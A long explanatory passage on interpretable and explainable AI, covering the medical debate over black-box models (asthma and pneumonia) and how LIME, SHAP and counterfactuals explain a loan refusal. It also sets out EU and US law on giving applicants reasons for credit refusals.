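Rudin is right that accuracy and readability don't have to conflict. When a model's inputs are a few dozen meaningful medical findings, making it readable often sacrifices little or no accuracy. But the loss varies so much between datasets that nobody can assume it is zero without checking. That favours her weaker proposal, which would require developers to measure it.

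### Trials in place of explanations

The philosopher Alex London disputes that doctors need to understand a model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trials and experience showed that the drugs helped. Convincing explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until trials proved the theory false. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand harms patients if it misses more illness.

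He also interprets the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly predicted who would die *under normal care* and that hospitals could use such predictions to find patients who need more than normal care. In his view, the mistake was to use them for a different decision, which nobody had tested. London therefore wants regulators to approve a model only for the decisions on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He adds that a readable model may tempt people to mistake its associations for causes.

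In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues agree with Rudin that after-the-fact explanations of a black box give only "ersatz understanding", but conclude that regulators should ask for clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, rather than explanations. Most physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the regulator's approval. For a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, Babic and colleagues care more about accuracy than understanding. If a model decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they want an interpretable one, even if it is less accurate, because patients are entitled to know how the choice is made.

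The two sides partly agree. Babic and colleagues accept that complex models may have no advantage when there are relatively few, meaningful findings, as in the pneumonia records. Their main examples of an advantage are images and genetic sequences. Their alternative also depends on clinical trials, which often don't happen. They report that most medical AI devices in the United States had reached the market through a route that usually requires no such trial.

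Caruana (2017) says that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it. London also wants stronger evidence than a test score, so their disagreement depends on what kind of test could have caught the asthma error.

### Which tests would have caught the asthma error

The researchers' test would have missed the asthma error. Ambrosino and colleagues report that clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients a model classified as low-risk. One rule set met this standard, classifying 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, of whom 15 had died. But all the test patients had been treated in hospital, and the asthmatic ones had survived for the same reason as those in the training data. Deleting a rule that classified asthmatic patients as low-risk could have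 made the model's score worse. Records from other hospitals would have had the same problem, unless those hospitals treated asthma differently.

A later dataset came closer. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) studied 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. It counted deaths, severe complications, and admissions to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. An asthmatic patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would now count as a bad outcome. Asthma might still have looked safe, because patients admitted to intensive care as a precaution who never got that ill would not count, and because doctors had chosen who stayed at home, presumably picking the mildest cases.

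London suggests that with full treatment records, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But it could learn this only if the records included enough seriously ill asthmatic patients who didn't receive intensive care, and such patients are rare because good doctors make sure they get it.

Assigning patients at random to home or hospital would have exposed the error if enough of them had asthma. But Cooper and his colleagues noted in their 1997 study that this would be unethical because some very ill people would be sent home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some could consult the model, and then comparing the two groups' patients.

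Even that trial could have missed the problem. Suppose each group has 2,000 patients, of whom about 200 die and 100 have asthma. Doctors using the model send 50 of the asthmatic patients home, and the risk of death for those 50 rises from 4% to 12%, which raises expected deaths among them from two to six. Chance could easily change the group's total by a dozen, and a small benefit to everyone else would hide the harm. To detect it, the researchers would have to report results for asthmatic patients separately and enrol many more of them.

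The doctors might also ignore the model's advice about asthma, since they already knew to treat these patients aggressively. The trial would then correctly show that the model is safe when such doctors use it, but not whether a hospital could safely let it decide alone. This fits the conclusion of a 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, that the case against black boxes is compelling when they act autonomously but not for all unexplained medical AI.

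Readable models need trials as well. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) presents a rule, also derived from 14,199 inpatients, that sorts patients into five risk classes. Doctors could not tell from reading the rule whether the patients it classed as low-risk would do well at home.

The 1997 study stated that all its models relied on the assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A critic could have challenged this assumption without looking inside any of the models. But it is true of many patients, and researchers can't test every possible exception separately in a trial. The asthma rule identified a group for whom the assumption was false, so researchers planning a trial would have known to watch those patients closely or, more safely, not to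 use the model for them.

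## Explaining a refused loan with feature scores and counterfactuals

A lender that keeps its black box, against Rudin's advice, still has to tell refused applicants something. It can use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of each refusal. This can be a feature attribution, like the ones for chess pieces, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval.

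The applicant from the earlier loan examples earns 3,000 a month and owes 1,350 a month. The model below is invented, and small enough for a reader to check every explanation of it. Amounts in the model are in thousands.

```
score = 0.2 + max(0, debts − 0.5·income + 0.75)     (refuse if score > 0.7)
```

This is a neural network with one hidden unit. The applicant's score is 0.8, so the model refuses the loan. No score can fall below 0.2, because the hidden unit never outputs less than zero. A real credit model has many more inputs and parameters, but LIME and SHAP, the two best-known attribution methods, can work without the formula by running the model on real or made-up applicants and recording the scores.

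### A straight line fitted around one applicant

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It approximates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. The program makes up many variations of the applicant and gets the model's score for each. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

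Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the credit model's score for variation z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as using too many inputs. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between applicant x and variation z grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks.

If the variations stay close to this applicant, LIME finds that every extra 100 of debts raises the score by 0.10 and every extra 100 of income lowers it by 0.05, exactly as the formula does there. With a large σ, people with much higher incomes count too, and many of them have the minimum score of 0.2, so the fitted line is flatter than the model is around the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no straight line that fits if a model bends sharply even near the case, but the program can measure and report the misfit.

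### Dividing the score between income and debts

SHAP averages the difference each input makes to a model's output, so it has to run the model with some inputs left out. Spinnato could take chess pieces off the board, but a credit model can't score an applicant whose income is blank. SHAP therefore fills the blank with incomes from a comparison group and averages the resulting scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the share of input i as

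φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison group. The factorials make φᵢ an average over all the orders in which one could fill in the applicant's values. With two inputs there are two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

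The lender could compare this applicant with its typical borrowers, who earn 4,000 and owe 1,050, or with people it only just approved, who earn 3,100 and owe 1,200. For simplicity, everyone in each group has the same figures.

| Figures put into the model | Score, using typical borrowers | Score, using narrowly approved borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Group's income and debts | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Applicant's income, group's debts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
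| Group's income, applicant's debts | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Applicant's income and debts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

```
Compared with typical borrowers
  income   ½·(0.50 − 0.20) + ½·(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.40
  debts    ½·(0.30 − 0.20) + ½·(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20

Compared with narrowly approved borrowers
  income   ½·(0.65 − 0.60) + ½·(0.80 − 0.75) = 0.05
  debts    ½·(0.75 − 0.60) + ½·(0.80 − 0.65) = 0.15
```

The main reason for the refusal has switched from income to debts, although the model and the applicant are the same in both calculations and both are correct. The applicant earns far less than a typical borrower but almost as much as the people who narrowly passed. These two groups are different foils, in Miller's sense, so they lead to different answers.

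Lundberg and Lee proved that these shares are the only ones with three desirable properties. The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average. A missing input gets no share. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its share does not fall. But the proof takes the treatment of missing inputs as given, so it doesn't establish which comparison group a lender should use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies the method to credit refusals, with approved applicants as the comparison, and notes that an exact sum shows only that the shares account for the difference from the chosen group. A lender that gives income as the main reason without naming the group has only partly explained the refusal, because the shares depend on the comparison.

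### Different runs and different methods

With 20 inputs, more than a million combinations are possible, so SHAP programs usually test a sample of them. They often sample the comparison group as well. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by running SHAP five times on the same model and applicant, each time with a different sample of 100 people as the comparison group.

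Two SHAP runs on the same applicant ranked different inputs first 42.9% of the time for a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten inputs each. Choosing the sample more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, one of them also about credit, the input that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. On those datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did.

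The shares barely moved between runs, but when several inputs have nearly equal shares, a tiny change can reorder them. A list of "top reasons" doesn't show how close they were. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the variation. A lender could also use all its records as the comparison group. One run in the Hwang study took about 24 hours for 9,000 applicants, or about ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the comparison group, comparing an applicant with all 36,000 people in the training data would take about an hour, which is practical for a disputed refusal but not for every application. The lender would still have to decide whether everybody is the right comparison group.

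Disagreement between methods has been a known problem for longer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has twenty inputs, than on criminal-justice data with seven.

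Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two methods can both be faithful to the model while measuring different things. In the toy model, LIME ranks debts first because the score changes fastest with each unit of debt. SHAP, with typical borrowers as the baseline, ranks income first because the applicant's income is so far from theirs.

Users rarely have a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. When the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for their choice were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals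 a fault. A doctor who chose this way might have discarded an explanation in which asthma lowered the risk of death.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train the model. This could spare a lender from choosing between conflicting explanations. But even when two methods agree, their results may not address the applicant's question.

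### An explanation that hides a biased model

LIME and SHAP both rely on made-up applicants, who can look unlike real ones. A dishonest lender can exploit this difference. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a model that based its decisions about the people in the German Credit data purely on gender, but did not use gender when given made-up applicants.

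LIME ranked an innocuous input, the size of the loan payments relative to income, as the most important for 91% of the test applicants. SHAP no longer ranked gender first for 85% of them. The disguise against LIME left all the biased decisions unchanged, but the model disguised against SHAP made the same decision as the original for only 80% of the applicants.

Researchers have continued to look for defences, including in *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor who suspects bias can more simply look at the decisions on real applicants. A model that decides by gender alone approves everyone of one gender and refuses everyone of the other, so a table of past decisions would show the bias immediately. Subtler bias would take more statistical work to find, but it would still be in the lender's records, because the disguise only affects decisions on made-up applicants.

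### Equal shares from models that behave differently

Shares may mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change, even if the lender is honest and calculates them perfectly. In the toy example, comparing the applicant with typical borrowers gives income twice as large a share as debts. But the applicant could get the loan by cutting debts by 100, while income would have to rise by 200.

A share may not even reveal the right direction. The table gives the scores of two invented models that use only debts:

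| Debts | 1,050 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the comparison group owes 1,050, SHAP gives debts a share of 0.30 in both models, because the shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's score of 0.80 and the group's 0.50. Repaying 50 would lower the applicant's score to 0.75 in model A but raise it to 0.85 in model B.

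*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves a general version of this for every method that is *complete* and *linear*. In a complete method, the shares add up to the difference between the score and the group's average. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

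Suppose someone uses the shares to guess whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Let the *sensitivity* be the chance of a correct guess for the least favourable model in which the score rises, and the *specificity* the same for models in which it falls. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The proof uses pairs of models like A and B. Any flexible enough family of models, including ordinary neural networks, contains one with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen share, because the model's behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce that share.

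The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight real datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other methods that depend only on the network's behaviour near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably.

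This is strong evidence against using SHAP shares as advice, but a lender may have other information. If it has designed its model so that the score never falls as debts rise, model B is impossible and the lender knows the direction without the shares. Any lender can also try the change and look at the new score, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate that a test of whether ten inputs affect the output would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time with about 20,000 runs of the model, provided that the output can't change too abruptly.

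*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that their theorem assumes complicated functions and offers no clear way forward. The second objection seems unfair, since they advise running the model. As for the first, the paper's own result is bleaker: shares for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated. It proposes giving shares to groups of inputs instead. The explanation of a refused loan might then give one share to all the inputs about existing debts, which many applicants would probably find easier to understand.

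### Finding faults in a model

Developers can often use an explanation that would be too unreliable to give an applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified messages from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate on test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the message headers that would not help it classify messages from other sources.

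The presence of "Posting" in the list was enough to make the developers suspicious, whatever its exact share or rank. Anyone could confirm the fault by deleting the word and running the program again. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. But a refused applicant usually sees only one list and can't check it.

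### The smallest change that leads to approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They argue that this helps people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without having to understand the model.

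To find such a statement, a program searches for a changed applicant x′ whose score is close to the desired score y′ and who differs as little as possible from the real applicant x. It minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people. This distance tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

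In the toy model, the applicant can reach the target score of 0.7 by lowering debts by 100 to 1,250 or raising income by 200 to 3,200. If debts typically vary by 200 and incomes by 800, the distances are 100/200 = 0.5 for debts and 200/800 = 0.25 for income, so the program recommends a higher income. If incomes typically vary by only 300, the distance for income is 0.67, and the program recommends lower debts. The "smallest" change therefore depends on the other people in the data, as does the largest SHAP share. Both statements are true of the model whichever one the program prints, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

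They tested the method on a small network that predicts law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. Their first choice of distance produced meaningless values for race, 0.3 and −0.4, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. After they restricted race to 0 or 1 and adopted the distance above, the search changed the exam score of each of five students. It also changed the race of the two black students to white.

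Counterfactuals that changed race showed that the network's predictions depended on it. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would have altered the prediction.

### Changes that alter the score but not the risk

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives closing a credit card as an example of possible advice. Suppose a larger model also counts an applicant's cards, because past borrowers with many cards defaulted more often. An applicant with five cards and a score of 0.72 closes one, and the score falls to 0.69. The counterfactual was correct, and the applicant gets the loan. But their income, debts and spending habits are unchanged, so they are no more likely to repay it.

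As with asthma and pneumonia, the pattern is true of the records but a poor guide to action. People who struggle with money may tend to open more cards, in which case closing one would remove a sign of the problem without fixing it. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals can have this limitation. They compare them to statements about a person's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality", and give the example of someone who trusts Capricorns.

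Counterfactuals also hold every other input constant, which people usually can't do. The toy model would approve the applicant if their income were 200 higher. Suppose they take a second job that pays this much but have to buy a car to get there, with repayments of 120 a month. Their score rises to 0.82, and the model refuses them again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to recommend actions rather than altered inputs. Recommending actions requires a causal model of how each one affects the other inputs.

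Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They add that changing inputs independently makes sense when people are looking for mistakes in their records. For example, a clerk who mistypes an applicant's income doesn't change the applicant's savings.

The objection is more serious for advice about the future, but useful advice doesn't always need a full causal model. An applicant who reduces monthly debts by 100 has more money left for the new loan, so this change plausibly lowers both the score and the risk. Lenders could limit their advice to such changes, but they would have to choose them using what they know about borrowers, because the search can't distinguish them from closing a card.

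### Contesting a refusal

Some refused applicants don't want to change anything, because they think the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish *recourse*, getting a different decision in future, from *contestability*, which they define as having information a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. They require only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to justify a review, not proof.

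Counterfactuals help most with exposing discrimination. If a woman learns that the model would have approved the same application from a man, she has strong grounds for complaint, even if a smaller change, such as slightly lower debts, would also have led to approval. But a lender that is allowed to choose which counterfactual to disclose can mention only the debts. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

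Recourse and contestability also need different information, because advice about the future has to concern things people can change, and evidence of discrimination usually doesn't. Testing for discrimination can also require changing several characteristics at once. A model might still refuse an applicant if only her race is changed to white or only her gender to male, but approve her if both are changed. With five characteristics that a lender must not use, there are 31 combinations to check. And if the model picks up gender only indirectly, from other inputs, there is no gender input to change. Wachter and colleagues think statistics on many decisions are generally better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

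An applicant might instead argue that the model is accurate in general but wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine a medical model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the model would not have predicted this" helps the patient's case only if the patient or an adviser knows the relevant medical facts.

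Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain value would have led to approval, she can calculate that hers is already lower and notice the error, but a counterfactual about her savings would not reveal it. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show her the figures it used. This would let her catch wrong inputs, but not a wrong calculation like Robodebt's averaging.

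Their main proposal is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. An applicant who suspects discrimination could change the gender on her application and see the new score, while one who doubts the bank's arithmetic could change the amount of a debt. Bilodeau and colleagues reached the same remedy mathematically, except that here the applicant rather than the lender chooses what to test. This makes explanation hacking harder because the lender no longer selects the answers.

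The limit exists because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But applicants may then use up their questions without asking the right one. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers who know the model, the field and earlier disputes to help applicants. Employing them would remove much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

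## What European and American law accepts as reasons for a credit refusal

Many applicants who are refused credit in the European Union and the United States have a legal right to reasons, but the two legal systems accept different kinds of explanation.

### A good score and a refused contract

A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract costing only 10 euros a month with a woman the courts call CK. A credit agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. Her dispute with the agency led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on how much people can find out about such assessments.

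The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide this. The agency had given her a score and stated that certain social and demographic data had equal weight in it. It challenged the order in court, arguing that the rest was protected as a trade secret. The court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough to meet its duty. But the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, even though it had told CK nothing new.

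CK challenged the council's decision, and the Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score it had given her implied very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal implied the opposite. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency owed CK at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
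- the formula that produced the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With all this information, someone good with numbers could recalculate CK's score and check whether the agency had used the formula it disclosed.

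### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this is required by EU law. The Court answered that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The GDPR also gives her the right to contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Complicated calculations don't excuse an agency from this duty to explain.

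In paragraph 59 of the judgment, however, the Court rejects two ways of meeting the duty. An agency can't just send a complex formula or describe every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. This rules out both a table of neural network weights and a full trace of a long traditional program. A trace of a short program should meet the standard more easily, since the Court objected to complexity and length, not to steps as such. Robodebt's few lines of arithmetic, for example, would probably have been acceptable.

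Paragraph 62 suggests that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient for the agency to answer the counterfactual question by telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The lender in the previous section's example could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's monthly debts had been 1,250 instead of 1,350.

A lender can pick a convenient counterfactual, but the judgment limits this somewhat. Under paragraph 61, the explanation must also let people understand which of their personal data were used in the decision. So if an agency used CK's address, a statement about her income alone should not be enough.

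The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the Vienna court confirms that the agency gave CK one result and the phone company another, the agency has to show her the real profile and explain why the two results differ. The explanation about equal weights is no use if it describes a different calculation, even if it was easy to understand.

It is less clear how CK could detect a false explanation. The Vienna court feared that her right would be useless if agencies could supply incorrect information unnoticed. The Court of Justice ruled that an agency that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let her check the explanation herself.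 It also ruled that an Austrian law conflicts with the GDPR because it generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

A judge may therefore see the formula while CK gets only a summary. This protects CK if the judge has someone run the formula on CK's data and compare the result with the summary. Otherwise, she has to trust the agency much as she did before.

Under the judgment, a company has to give little justification for its decision. The judgment cites official guidelines under which a company should tell people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. The "or" apparently allows an agency to name the criteria without defending them. CK might learn that her address lowered her score but not why an address should matter to a company selling a 10-euro phone contract.

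### Naming the factor without defending it

In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The original 1974 Act prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and the amendments added race, religion, age and other characteristics. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, contains the detailed rules.

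A lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. A loan officer who explained a program's refusal by citing missed payments that the program never read would break the accuracy requirement, even if the reason sounded sensible.

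But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". If its scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, it must give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant can't see how this relates to repaying a loan.

Regulation B thus requires lenders to answer only part of the process question, by naming the factors that mattered most. They don't have to answer the counterfactual question, and a notice that lists "length of residence" doesn't even show whether a longer stay would have helped. They don't have to answer the justification question either. The notice would be the same whether old cars predict default because repairs are expensive or because of some quirk in the lender's records that nobody has investigated.

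The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises Congress's several aims in requiring notices. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants should be able to improve their credit or correct mistakes. Naming a factor without giving details only partly helps applicants correct mistakes. If a clerk has typed two months instead of two years, the applicant can see from the words "length of residence" which entry to check, but still has to find out what the lender's file contains.

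### Two permitted ways to choose the main reasons

When a score combines many factors, the lender has to decide which ones were the main reasons for a refusal. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors where the applicant falls furthest short. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

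In this invented example, an applicant needs 100 points to pass:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Debts | 18 | 27 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 29 | 31 |
| Age of automobile | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 90 | 102 | 118 |

Compared with those who barely passed, the applicant is 9 points short on debts and 2 on income, so debts are the main reason. If the comparison is with all applicants, income becomes the main reason, because the shortfall is 14 points on income and 7 on debts. Changing the comparison group had the same effect on SHAP in the previous section. Regulation B accepts either answer, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to name the comparison it used. The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, although more than four are unlikely to help, according to the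 commentary. A lender could avoid most of the problem here by listing both income and debts.

The two methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard or the additive model for pneumonia. A neural network has no such points, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. The commentary also allows any method with substantially similar results, and a lender might argue that SHAP qualifies. But the CFPB cautioned in a footnote to its 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders would have to check that the approximation is accurate, which "may not be possible" with models that are hard to interpret.

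### Withdrawn guidance and a surviving regulation

Under that circular, a lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if the algorithm is too opaque for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The lender's failure to understand its own algorithm is not a defence. The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not pick reasons from the Bureau's sample checklist that don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

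The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It wanted to keep only guidance that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. While it reviewed the withdrawn documents, it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from them. In April 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

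Withdrawing the circulars did not change Regulation B. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices of refusal among its topics. The rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors actually scored makes no exception for complex models, so a court could reach the circulars' conclusions without relying on them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in lawsuits. But a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to fear that the CFPB will object.

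### A separate test of whether a factor is justified

American law did let people challenge whether a factor like the age of a car was justified, but separately from the notice. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which people could challenge a neutral-looking practice that put a protected group at a disadvantage. The commentary mentioned that neutral factors in credit scoring could be challenged this way. The Supreme Court has described such claims, in general, as aimed at practices that are also "otherwise unjustified by a legitimate rationale". If counting the age of cars had led a lender to refuse far more women than men, the lender might have had to defend the practice in court.

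The Bureau removed the test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act's text does not mention effects and that the old rule relied only on reports by congressional committees. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the change took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn it.

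In May 2026 the CFPB also dropped the reasons for refusals from the data it requires lenders to report on small business loans. Without such data, it is harder to show that a factor harms one group more than another.

### Two more European rights

The EU has adopted two further laws that deal with explanations. When a check of whether a consumer can afford a loan involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. This includes the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. As Górski explains, the processing only has to be involved in the assessment, whereas the right CK used applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase broadly in 2023, so a credit agency's score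 can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act covers decisions that use certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision affects them significantly and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide this right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring because the directive covers the subject. That is probably correct for ordinary consumer loans. Article 86 might still help someone the directive does not protect, such as a sole trader who is refused a business loan by an employee who has consulted a score.

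The directive also restricts which factors lenders may consider. Under Article 18(3), lenders must use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A European lender that considered the age of applicants' cars might therefore have to show that it is relevant, whereas Regulation B's notice rules only require an American lender to disclose that it used this factor.

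### Górski's case for requiring a justification

Górski argues that applicants should receive a justification as well as a technical explanation, and that courts should interpret the existing European rights this way. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a conclusion (the *context of discovery*) and the reasons that support it (the *context of justification*). A judge, for example, has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, which the losing party can challenge on appeal, but isn't expected to report what happened in their brain or mind during the hearing.

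He extends the comparison to credit agencies. A Polish court may consult an expert, but it can't justify its judgment just by saying that the expert has decided. A bank that buys a score from an agency should likewise have to do more than report the score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials treated families unfairly because they in effect accepted opaque risk assessments as reason enough.

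Górski also cites research, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of explanation tools. The tools highlighted the passages of a text that had most influenced a model, but the lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. This is good evidence against sending applicants raw SHAP shares, but weaker evidence against technical explanations in general, because applicants need no training to understand a sentence like "we would have approved you with debts of 1,250".

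Górski's better argument is that people may need to know a lender's reasoning to contest its decision. Someone told only that their car's age counted can correct the age if it is wrong. But to argue that the age is irrelevant, in general or in their case, they need to know why the lender considers it relevant. Górski cites European guidelines that call for such information, including why the categories of data are relevant and what statistics were used in the profile. He also reports that the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

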